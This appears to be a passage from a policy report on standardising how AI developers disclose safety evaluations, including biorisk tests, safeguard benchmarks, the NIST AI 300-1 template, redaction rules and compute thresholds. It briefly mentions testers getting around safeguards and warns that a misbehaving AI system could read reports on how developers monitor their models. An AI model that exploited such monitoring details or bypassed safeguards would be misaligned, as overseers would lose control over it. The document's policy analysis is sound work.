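High scores were also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of the work of making a weapon. For example, one set of questions asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. So the evaluations that best fit a standard form can become uninformative when models get good enough to worry about.

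The other evaluations may come closer to real misuse, but readers could learn very little from the reports. Anthropic ran a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. The baseline group, who had only the internet, scored 25%, and Anthropic set a fivefold increase as its threshold for significant additional risk. That would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't say in the model card whether a score could exceed 100%, so Ho and Berg couldn't tell what the threshold meant.

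Regulators can't sensibly fix the design of such a trial, because researchers are still learning how to run one. But a few characters in a field for the lowest and highest possible scores would have answered Ho and Berg's question. They argue that the need to withhold dangerous information can't explain omissions like this, and the range of a score seems unlikely to help a terrorist. A custom test can have fixed fields for its scale, baseline, participants and duration even if nobody else runs it.

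Fixed descriptions still wouldn't make one company's trial comparable with another's. Ho and Berg point out that nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability. Only a shared test can show how the models compare. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they had tested for biological risk. Better definitions wouldn't help readers learn about those companies' testing unless the law also required the fields.

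### A common format for safeguards

Safeguards are a promising subject for shared measures because companies use different filters for much the same purpose. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers report how well their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, and how often the safeguards wrongly block harmless requests. Developers would also report how easily testers got around the safeguards and how the model performed once they had.

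Asking developers to report both the dangerous requests their filters allow and the harmless ones they block makes the figures harder to manipulate. A filter that refuses every question about biology would block all the dangerous ones, so a developer could get a perfect score on the first measure by making its product useless to scientists. The rate of wrongly blocked requests would reveal this. China's security standard also sets limits on both kinds of error.

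The proposal also calls for separate reporting on each major way of offering a model. A company might put strict filters on its consumer app, lighter ones on its service for software developers, and lighter ones still on a programme for approved researchers. A single figure for the model would describe at most one of these three setups. But separate reporting makes the form longer. Four risk categories, three forms of access and two error rates already make 24 numbers per benchmark.

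GovAI's report also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results into an overall rating against different kinds of attacker. These ratings would help officials who must decide quickly, but they depend on how the designers weight each part, and two very different sets of safeguards could get the same level. Current tests mostly cover safeguards built around the model itself and provide little information about access controls or monitoring after release, so it seems too early to write the levels into law. The law could require the error rates sooner, as long as the agency can replace the benchmark used to measure them.

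### How NIST AI 300-1 layers its requirements

The base template requires only one field, which identifies the model. It recommends a second, on the organisation's governance practices, and makes the remaining six, including evaluation, optional.

Any interested party can then write a profile that adds fields, tightens the base template's designations or attaches conditions to them. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would leave it optional.

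Their own default profile for models recommends an evaluation section and divides it into smaller fields. These are the main ones.

| Evaluation field | Designation | What the developer enters |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Recommended | How it tested the model, and which tests used people, automated methods or both |
| Evaluation datasets | Recommended | A record for each dataset, or a description if the dataset is secret |
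| Third-party evaluation | Optional | Who tested the model, what they covered and what access they had |
| Quantitative and qualitative analyses | Optional | Performance overall and broken down into groups |
| Performance limitations | Recommended if testing revealed limits that users might not notice | Those limits |
| Metrics and results | Recommended | Scores, particularly on established benchmarks |
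| Intended use evaluated | Required if the developer reports results separately for more than one task | The task that each group of results concerns |
| Robustness | Optional | Performance on unfamiliar data and under attack |
| Reliability of results | Optional | How stable and repeatable the results are, including confidence intervals |
| Risk and impact analyses | Recommended if someone has publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one | Known risks, including those that remain |

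Of these fields, only the intended use can be required, and only if the developer publishes results. No field specifically covers elicitation or the number of attempts.

A very short document can therefore conform to the default profile. Here is an invented example: "Alder 3 is a text model with 40 billion parameters. Documentation version 1.0. Licence terms are at this link." If the developer has set no retirement date for Alder 3 and doesn't require attribution, this document probably conforms. The developer could then truthfully attest that it does, and a buyer who didn't know the profile's details might assume the document covered testing.

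The draft is stricter about where information goes. If a document contains information that matches a field's description, the developer must put that information, or a reference to it, in the field and keep irrelevant material out. A developer that chooses to publish test results therefore can't scatter them through a marketing document and still claim conformity. This makes voluntary disclosures easier to find, but it may also give a reluctant developer another reason to publish nothing.

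The default profiles require more for datasets than for models. If someone has publicly traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, its provider must include a risk analysis, which is only recommended for a model in the same position. Providers must also describe how they validated a dataset that has a defined use, but they don't have to evaluate a model that has one. Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain the difference.

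A regulator that wanted to build on the draft would have to close two loopholes. First, a profile may require a smaller field only when the developer has filled in the larger one above it. If a regulator required confidence intervals on those terms, a developer could avoid giving them by leaving out its results, so the regulator would have to require the results too. Second, the ban on weakening designations protects only the base template. The default profile is an example, and a company that dislikes it can write an alternative that makes evaluation optional again, so a law would have to name the profile that developers must follow.

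A certification body may also take a simpler route and require a recommended field under its own scheme. A government buyer could do much the same by refusing to buy models whose documents leave the results blank, without waiting for anyone to revise the template.

### Why NIST left evaluation optional

Amironesei and Dunietz say they kept the base template small and left the detail to profiles for flexibility. The template is meant for every kind of AI model and for organisations of any size, from the developer of a leading chatbot to a small firm that predicts equipment failures. A field that makes sense for one may be a burden for the other. They also warn that longer documents are harder to understand and keep current.

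A small base should also be easier to get adopted as a standard. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to the American committee that feeds into ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, where it will need consensus. In the outline, NIST said it would specify fields with broad support and leave much of the detailed guidance to later work, perhaps a second document.

That support is thin for evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a separate draft, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Another draft from August 2026 gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Both fit with a reluctance to prescribe tests, but they don't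 justify leaving out basic facts about the test used, since a custom evaluation needs more explanation than a well-known one.

NIST's position loosened between the 2025 outline and the July draft. The outline recommended that developers fill in all eight top-level fields, and its more detailed example told them to include any measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. The July draft made identification compulsory, but it dropped the general recommendation for six fields and said only that developers "may" include measures of uncertainty.

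Business groups had pressed in that direction. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the outline's model template as flexible but wanted less prescriptive language overall. He asked NIST to drop the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters (training settings). The July draft makes all three optional. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Extended Outline* (2025), BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, objected to public detail about data and training. It wanted different documents for different audiences, and asked NIST to consider mapping the template to existing rules such as those in the EU and California.

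The mapping is a good idea even if the rest is not. A developer that has to report the same fact under three names will make mistakes, and readers will struggle to match the answers. The mapping would also show which EU and California requirements have no counterpart in NIST's template.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the outline covered models and datasets but not whole AI systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group argued that many of the most serious risks arise from the way a system's components interact. It also asked for disclosure of any overlap between training and test data. The July draft still leaves systems to future work and has no field for the overlap.

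The objection about systems is the more fundamental of the two, because NIST's template has no natural place to record the tools and filters that can change a model's score. Amironesei and Dunietz reply, fairly, that they found too little established practice in documenting whole systems to base a standard on. A regulator could still partly address the objection by requiring developers to list the components that were switched on during each test.

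### Comply or explain

Another way to combine precision with flexibility is to set a precise default and let developers depart from it if they explain why. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have either followed the provisions of a corporate governance code or explained why they haven't. One rule in the EU's Code of Practice similarly requires developers to provide any available reports from outside evaluations or justify having none.

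The default confidence interval might be a 95% interval calculated from the number of questions. A developer whose questions come in related groups could use a better method and explain the change. A developer without a human baseline could explain that no suitable experts were available. Requiring these explanations is more demanding than a rule against blanks, because "not applicable" would need a reason that a reader could assess.

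When companies can give a reason instead of following the standard, the usual problem is boilerplate. If ten companies write that an uncertainty interval "would not be meaningful in this context", all ten have complied but readers have learned nothing. A regulator can reduce this by offering a short list of accepted reasons and requiring a sentence of detail with each. It can then count how often each company uses each reason, and question those that always choose the same one. Accepting reasons makes sense for a field such as statistical method, where a developer may have a good reason for an unusual choice, but not for the identity of the model tested, which a developer should always know.

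### Keeping the list current

A regulator can also set dates for revising the list. It might review the settings in a test description every year and let each named benchmark expire unless the regulator renews it. Expiry removes an obsolete test by default, whereas an ordinary review can leave it on the list because nobody got around to deleting it.

Formal standards bodies are too slow to standardise these fields. NIST started its project in March 2025 partly because AI standards were not keeping up with the technology, and it acknowledges that combining speed with rigour is hard. It took 16 months to publish a first full draft, which must now go through the consensus process. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document afterwards. On Ho and Berg's evidence, a biology benchmark that was challenging in March 2025 could easily be saturated before a standard that named it came into force.

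Some of the work of choosing standard fields could be automated. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compared NIST's 2025 template with about 1.58 million model cards from Hugging Face, matching headings and counting words to look for topics that developers commonly cover but the template neglects. Models whose cards more closely resembled the template tended to have more downloads, but the correlations were weak (about 0.3 in two samples) and disappeared among the most popular models.

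The method isn't ready to be used for editing a template. Bajcsy and Keyrouz list template words that supposedly never appear in the cards, including "number", "available" and "benchmarks". That can hardly be true of more than a million documents about AI models, so something probably went wrong in the processing. They also say that people must review any changes.

Regulators need mandatory fields mainly for facts that developers don't already publish, so common practice is a poor guide to which fields to require. Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat common practice as best practice, which is reasonable for a template meant to help people reuse models. A mandatory template built that way would leave out the number of attempts, because so few reports include it. It would be better to base revisions on the questions that officials and buyers still had to ask after reading the reports.

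Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare disclosures over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rewrote its indicators for 2025, which made the fall in the average score hard to interpret. A regulator can limit this problem by continuing to require the same basic facts about each test and revising only the lists attached to them. When it replaces a benchmark, it can require results on both the old and the new one for one round of releases, so that readers can see how the two relate.

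### Statute or agency?

How far the fields should be standardised depends on who can change the list. If a legislature writes every field into a statute, companies get certainty and voters can see who made the decision, but each correction needs another act. If it delegates the details to an agency, the agency can consult testers and update the form in months. The agency can still settle those details before developers act, which makes them a rule in Kaplow's terms even though the statute left them open.

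The European Commission and New York's new office can add reporting items without new legislation. No agency in California or Illinois can do so for transparency reports, so the seven facts those states require will probably stay the same until their legislatures change them, even if everyone agrees that the list should include the model's name.

Delegation has its own risks. An agency may do nothing, lack the staff to write good definitions, or yield to the companies it regulates, which will know more about testing than it does. A legislature can guard against the worst of these risks by setting a deadline for the agency's first form and putting the most stable requirements in the statute, such as a duty to report results and identify the version behind each one. Borrowing NIST's ban on weaker designations would keep a later agency from removing those requirements. The ban shouldn't cover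 the agency's own lists, because the agency needs to be able to remove obsolete benchmarks and settings.

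## Who should see each field, and what may be withheld?

Developers can safely publish most of the facts that readers need to interpret an evaluation, such as the version tested, the number of attempts and the human scores. The details they have good reason to keep secret are mostly test questions, ways around a model's safeguards and information about how they train their models. A regulator can usually see even those. A disclosure rule should therefore name the readers of each field and require developers to mark and explain anything they withhold from those readers. The EU's Model Documentation Form names the readers of each field, and California's SB 53 includes part of the requirement to mark and explain what is withheld.

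### Four kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean publishing a fact, giving it to customers, filing it with a regulator, or keeping it ready for someone entitled to request it. Large developers in California publish their transparency reports but confidentially file their summaries of risk from internal use. In the EU, developers keep most of the Form's contents ready in case the AI Office requests them.

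A filing can also become public later, because American agencies often have to release their records on request. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. It also restricts the internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know. If a law requires a filing but doesn't address public access, general records law determines whether the public can read it.

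The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form with 36 named items, each with boxes showing which of three readers should get it.

| Intended readers | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers | 17 | Model name, release date, architecture, intended uses, types of data |
| AI Office and national authorities only | 16 | Training process, data selection, checks for bias, computation, energy |
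| Downstream providers only | 3 | Means of integration, required hardware, required software |

The AI Office and the national authorities can each see some version of 33 items, and downstream providers can see some version of 20. The Form has no column for the public, so none of the 36 items is meant for publication. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information. Customers will find the model's name and release date on a product page, but the Form gives them no right to the 16 items reserved for authorities.

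Different readers may also get the same fact at different levels of precision. The AI Office gets the amount of training computation to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while a national authority gets only the order of magnitude and a customer gets nothing. Rounding is a good compromise for training computation, but it works less well for test scores. In the earlier SB 53 example, Company B's model scored 61% against a threshold of 65%. If the company had published only a range of 50% to 75%, readers couldn't have told whether the score was above or below the threshold.

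Developers should give customers the items meant for them without being asked, but authorities get theirs only on request. Requests may cover only strictly necessary items, and national authorities have to make theirs through the AI Office. As a result, a regulator that never asks about an ordinary model may know less about it than the developer's customers do.

### Details that could help an attacker

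Publishing the details of a safety test may help someone cause harm, or may draw attention to a kind of attack that few people had considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts 18 kinds of information with both dangers in mind. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Tier | Readers | Information |
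|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, outline of methods, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation techniques |
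| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data that improves a model's biology scores, private datasets |

Disclosure is most dangerous for an unfixed vulnerability, a question that names a pathogen and a laboratory step, or a complete threat model, which describes who might attack and how. Disclosing the number of questions, the margin of error or the human scores poses little danger. The Forum places human scores in the public tier because they "likely would not exacerbate risks".

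Regulators can treat the first tier as a list of what the industry's own association considers generally safe to publish. The list includes one example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous parts redacted. Yet the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded, all issued in the months after the Forum's brief, lacked such examples, and safety concerns are a poor explanation for the omission.

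Elicitation is a harder case. The Forum puts it in the second tier but acknowledges that many experts wanted it to be public. It suggests that developers could publish the number of hours testers spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. These facts would help a reader interpret a low score while telling an attacker very little. A regulator could create a public field for the effort and an officials-only field for the exact prompts and software.

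The weakest part of the scheme is that the treatment of eight of the 18 items may depend on the results. For example, the Forum would normally have a developer name the model it tested, but not if the model was unreleased and the test revealed an exploitable weakness in it. If companies publish details when results are reassuring and withhold them when results are alarming, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Readers who know about the practice can also guess the result from the missing details. It would be better to decide before the test how to treat each field, with a temporary exception for vulnerabilities. The Forum itself would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

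The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because outsiders need evidence to check such a claim, and a test the model failed is less likely to reveal anything useful to attackers.

An attacker might also be an AI system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) advises developers to consider, when deciding what to redact, whether a misbehaving system could read the report. That possibility is a strong reason to withhold exactly how a company monitors its own models, but not a reason to withhold whether it monitors them.

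### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing it generally ends its legal protection, but filing it confidentially normally doesn't, so trade secrecy is mainly an objection to publication.

The objection is strong for training methods, the training data mix, and custom software that improves a model's performance, but weak for the version tested, the number of attempts, and the name of the outside evaluator. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build the model from knowing that a company ran a test ten times.

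Disclosure rules are harder to set for models that companies use internally, since facts about these models can reveal plans and working methods. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) go through these facts by category in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* and usually recommend changing who sees a fact, how precisely it is stated or when it is disclosed.

| Fact | Objection | Proposed treatment |
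|---|---|---|
| Which model family an internal model belongs to | Could reveal a new training run well before release | Tell regulators and auditors first; publish after a short delay |
| Share of computing power used by internal models | Could reveal strategy and push rivals to speed up | Publish a rough or normalised figure; give details to regulators or under confidentiality agreements |
| Tasks that internal models perform | Could reveal how the company works | Publish a general list; show the exact workflows to trusted outsiders |

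Charnock and colleagues think most of the risks are manageable, partly because developers already publish similar facts. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff were on average four times as productive when using its Mythos Preview model. But they concede that no arrangement fully removes the risk to a company's reputation. A developer may not want even a regulator to know that its models work for days without supervision. Oversight is meant to uncover such facts, so a rule should state that embarrassment is not a ground for withholding them. Otherwise companies will probably describe potential embarrassment as commercial sensitivity.

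Andrea Martinez argues in a law review post that SB 53's transparency duties put trade secrets at risk and could expose developers to contractual liability. The act lets a developer redact its own trade secrets but doesn't mention a supplier's or testing firm's secrets, which the developer may have promised to protect. Other laws might cover some of these. Drafters could fix this by adding third parties' secrets to what developers may redact.

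### Keeping test questions out of training data

Published test questions may end up in the data used to train later models, which could then score well by remembering the answers. This is a strong reason to withhold the full question set and answer key of a private test, even when the questions are harmless.

The risk of exposing test questions can also be a reason to withhold samples. Suppose developers had to publish the random samples that the EU's Code requires them to send to the AI Office, and each set covered five different questions. For a test with 33 questions, like Anthropic's private test on biological weapons, an average of 39% of the questions would be public after three releases and 81% after ten (1 − (28/33)¹⁰). For a test with 1,000 questions, at most 5% would be public after ten. Developers could avoid this by publishing the same question every time and excluding it from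 the score.

The risk of leakage doesn't justify hiding the number of questions, their format, who wrote them or how the model scored, because none of these would help a model answer. It also doesn't justify withholding a public benchmark's questions, which anyone can already read. If anything, the risk strengthens the case for requiring developers to report whether they checked for overlap between the test and the training data.

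### Showing the detail to an independent party

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, gives readers some assurance about details they can't see. A developer can leave a hazardous detail out of its model report without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that party. In the Forum's second tier, by contrast, trusted readers see the detail but don't have to tell the public anything about it.

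STREAM also shows how much of a hazardous question can remain readable. In its invented example, the developer hides the name of the pathogen and the modification but keeps the list of what an answer must cover. In the redacted sample answer, the developer marks that four protocol steps, about 600 words, are missing. The developer states that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the question calls for a long practical plan, which they couldn't tell about Anthropic's 33 questions.

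The outside party's statement may still be nearly worthless if it confirms only that the details exist, as in "We have seen the elicitation details." Readers could better interpret a low score if a truly independent party wrote, "The testers spent 200 hours and used methods at least as strong as ours." STREAM also lets developers substitute such statements for any detail they reasonably believe the public shouldn't see, so a reluctant company could hide a lot. A regulator could limit this by specifying which fields a statement can replace and what the statement must cover.

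The rule must also specify who controls the wording. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares ways of publishing the findings of evaluators who work inside a company. If they publish only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, outsiders can't judge whether the company dealt with the problems it found. Another option gives the company a limited time to point out errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. That seems the better model for STREAM's statements too, since a company that could rewrite the statement would in effect be vouching for itself.

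### SB 53's redaction rule

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the redacted information for five years. A notice might read, "Two sentences on how testers bypassed the safeguards, removed to protect public safety." The developer can be vaguer if even this description would cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent.

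The rule has a large gap because it covers only what a developer removes from a document. Company A published one paragraph about its test and gave no score, but it redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out. A redaction rule has little effect unless a field requires the information.

The act also doesn't require developers to give the state an unredacted copy of the transparency report. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, developers must send the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, unless national security law requires redactions. They may remove sensitive material from the published summary, and the Code doesn't require them to mark where they did so. Regulators could combine the better part of each approach by requiring a full copy for the agency and marked redactions in the public version.

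### Silent omission or "withheld"?

Suppose ten developers publish reports and none describes how it elicited its model's abilities. If the law permits silent omission, readers learn nothing from the missing details. If the law instead requires the field in every report, three developers might give the details, four might enter "withheld: public safety", two "withheld: trade secret" and one "not known". Readers would still lack the details from seven developers, but they would know that one of them kept no record. Officials could ask the six that withheld the details why three competitors were able to publish the same kind of information.

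*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) accepts that developers may have to restrict some evidence, but advises that they "should not simply omit the material without explanation". *Silent Revision* (2026) offers indirect evidence of what happens when nobody requires such explanations. It found that readers could not identify two-thirds of the material changes to developers' published safety frameworks from the developers' own accounts, and that these changes tended to loosen the frameworks. These were revisions rather than redactions, and silence doesn't prove an intent to conceal, but developers evidently don't mark every important change when they have a choice.

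But marking a field "withheld" can itself reveal a dangerous result, which is another reason to treat a field the same way whatever the test finds. Companies may also enter "trade secret" everywhere out of habit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a remedy for research findings, in which a committee with outside members decides on each restriction, named people are responsible for it, and others can contest it or its extension past a set review date. A committee for every field would be too slow for a commercial release, but adding a responsible person's name and an expiry date would take a minute and make it harder to withhold a fact indefinitely without thinking about it.

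### Is secrecy overused?

McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports often omit basic details of method. Many of the missing facts, such as the highest possible score in Anthropic's bioweapons trial, are neither hazardous nor commercially valuable. Some omissions may be due to haste rather than secrecy, but a mandatory field would help with both.

Developers can reply that a company can always publish more later but can't take back what it has published. The Frontier Model Forum wants information to circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard, and it warns that safety research may unexpectedly uncover exploitable weaknesses. This is a good reason for caution about attack methods and vulnerabilities, but a weak reason to withhold the number of attempts. It also doesn't justify keeping hazardous details from regulators, whom the Forum accepts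 as possible readers in both of its restricted tiers.

A regulator that collected details of every developer's vulnerabilities would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. The AI Act requires officials who receive documentation to protect it with adequate cybersecurity, but no agency can rule out a breach. For the few most dangerous details, it may be safer for officials to inspect the records at the developer's offices and keep only a note of what they saw.

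## Who should have to report, when, and at what cost?

Developers that train models with very large amounts of computation have the heaviest reporting duties. In California, New York and Illinois, those duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds exempt nearly all small companies, but they also miss some capable small models, most modified models, and well-funded startups with little revenue. Basic facts about a test cost little to report once the developer has run it. American courts are also more likely to uphold a duty to report such facts than a duty to give an opinion about risk.

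### Computation and revenue

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that Commission guidelines set the EU's lower threshold. The three state acts all use the same two tests.

| Trigger | Where | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations, for a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text | EU | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, training-data summary |
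| More than 10²⁵ operations | EU | The Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer must also document its evaluations |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | California, New York, Illinois | The seven basic facts |
| More than 10²⁶ operations, and over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | California, New York, Illinois | Safety framework, four summaries, reports on internal use |

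By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters would therefore reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have to document its evaluations in detail for the EU but would have no obligations under California's SB 53.

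The EU's lower threshold covers fairly small models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's eight reference models have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train.

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. But it only roughly indicates what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of them. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the department can't make those changes itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney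 general change by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The state laws have a clear gap for small models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing, larger one. The state definitions count the operations used for the original training run and for any later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". They don't mention distillation, and a distilled model is probably a new model rather than a changed version of the old one. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and 2 × 10²⁵ to distil a small one. The EU would presume that the small model poses systemic risk, but the company could probably release it in California without a transparency report.

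Training computation also excludes the computation used to run a model after training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 at some reasoning effort settings than at others, although its training computation was the same.

The revenue test is meant to limit the heavier duties to companies that can afford them. California's legislature raised it from $100 million to $500 million during debate on the bill, partly to answer opponents. New York first defined large developers by computation and then adopted California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

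Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI startup can afford, though. A company that has raised $3 billion from investors and sold $40 million of services could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publish only the seven facts, none of which concerns testing. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in February escapes the heavier duties until the following January. The test in New York's original act would have fit such companies better. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and a company that can spend that much on one training run can afford to write up its tests.

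### Open-weight and modified models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, the developer must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model, and publish its architecture, parameters and usage information, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The three states have no such exemption, and publishing weights counts as deployment because it lets other people copy and modify the model. But New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

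Once a model's weights are public, someone else may retrain it, and the original developer's report no longer describes the result. State law probably doesn't cover whoever retrains it. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation to train a frontier model, and California's definition is the same. A company that downloads such a model and retrains it for a few days uses far less computation than that, even if the retraining removes the model's safeguards.

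In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and those duties cover only the modification. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵. The European Commission calls such cases exceptional. It also acknowledges in its guidelines that the rule is hard to apply when the original figure is unknown (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The company may be unable to calculate the threshold, because under the Model Documentation Form developers give the original figure to authorities but not to customers.

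A modification's effect on safety has little to do with how much computation it took. A month of extra training in Finnish grammar could use far more computation than an afternoon spent removing safeguards. A better rule would require anyone who sells a modified model to report a few facts they already know: the identifier of the original, what they changed, and whether they repeated the safety tests. This wouldn't reach people who upload modified models anonymously, but it would help companies that buy from an identifiable seller.

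### Before release, at release or after a change

The three states require the report before or at release. Most developers will presumably wait until release, when nobody outside the company has had time to read it. Under the EU's Code, a developer must have its safety framework ready at least two weeks before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The Model Report is normally due by the day of release.

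Requiring the results earlier would give officials time to object but make the report less accurate. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a report filed a month ahead is more likely to describe a version that is never released. A regulator could collect the results early, then require the developer on release day either to confirm in one line that the released version is the one tested or to list the differences.

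Changes after release are harder to handle. Suppose a developer publishes a report on its model in March. In April it retrains the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, in June it adds a tool for running code, and in September it swaps in a smaller, cheaper model under the same name. A buyer who finds the report in October may not realise that it describes a model the company no longer sells, even though every statement in it was true when it was published.

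The Code requires documentation for each model version, so someone has to define what counts as a new version, and the obvious definitions all have problems.

| A new version begins when | Problem |
|---|---|
| The weights change | Trivial fixes need a full report, while new tools and filters need none |
| Retraining passes a set share of the original computation | Misses cheap changes that matter |
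| A test score moves by a set amount | Depends on the test, and chance can produce the change |
| The developer's own criteria are met, as in the state laws | Every company can use different criteria |

Chance alone can trigger the score rule. If a model would answer 60% of all questions correctly, its scores on two separate sets of 100 questions will differ by at least five points about half the time. With sets of 1,000 questions, that happens only about 2% of the time. A five-point trigger therefore makes sense only for long tests.

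A trigger based on the size of a change can also miss gradual improvement. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, ten updates that each add two points will never set off a five-point trigger, even though the model ends up 20 points better. The developer therefore has to compare each version with the last one that had a full report.

A rule can combine these definitions. The developer would give every change to the weights, tools or safeguards a new identifier and a dated line in a public log, which takes minutes. It would have to file a full new report only after it weakened a safeguard, gave the model a new way to act, or found that the result of a long test had changed by more than the set amount. The October buyer could at least see from the log that the March report was out of date.

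### Models used only inside the company

Internal use doesn't trigger a public report in any of the three states, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation. Only large developers have to cover internal use in their frameworks and confidential summaries. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less could therefore use a very capable model internally for years and would have to report only critical safety incidents. In the EU, a developer can also delay its Model Report by keeping its best model in-house.

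### "AI Model Facts" and the burden on small firms

The best-known argument for a short list comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that disclosure mandates burden startups, which he calls "Little Tech", the most. Companies face penalties for errors, so they have to check every statement. A large company can give that work to lawyers it already employs, while a startup may have to take engineers off the product to do it. A startup may also face different rules in every state. Perault expects the market to become more concentrated as a result. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has a direct financial interest in keeping their costs down.

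He proposes a fact sheet for each new base model, with these fields as examples:

- the date when the training data ends
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- where the company has its headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- scores on objective, standardised benchmarks, if they are well established and cheap to run

The developer would update the sheet when it knew that something material had changed or was wrong. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model would report only what they know, such as their own location and the fine-tuned model's scores.

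The last field on Perault's list makes it more demanding in one respect than California's seven facts, which include no test results. A bare score has all the problems of the "60 out of 100" example, but Perault doesn't propose adding the exact version tested or the number of attempts. Both would largely pass his own test that a field be useful, factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, since they are plain facts that the testers should already know.

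The main reply to Perault is that the thresholds already exempt small firms. A startup that builds on another company's model has no duties under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, and one that trains its own model has to disclose even the seven facts only if training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. This answers most of his complaint about those laws, but not his complaints about California's training-data law, AB 2013, which has no computation threshold, or about the EU, where the rules can cover a model with a billion parameters. The AI Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of a year's sales.

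### How much does reporting cost?

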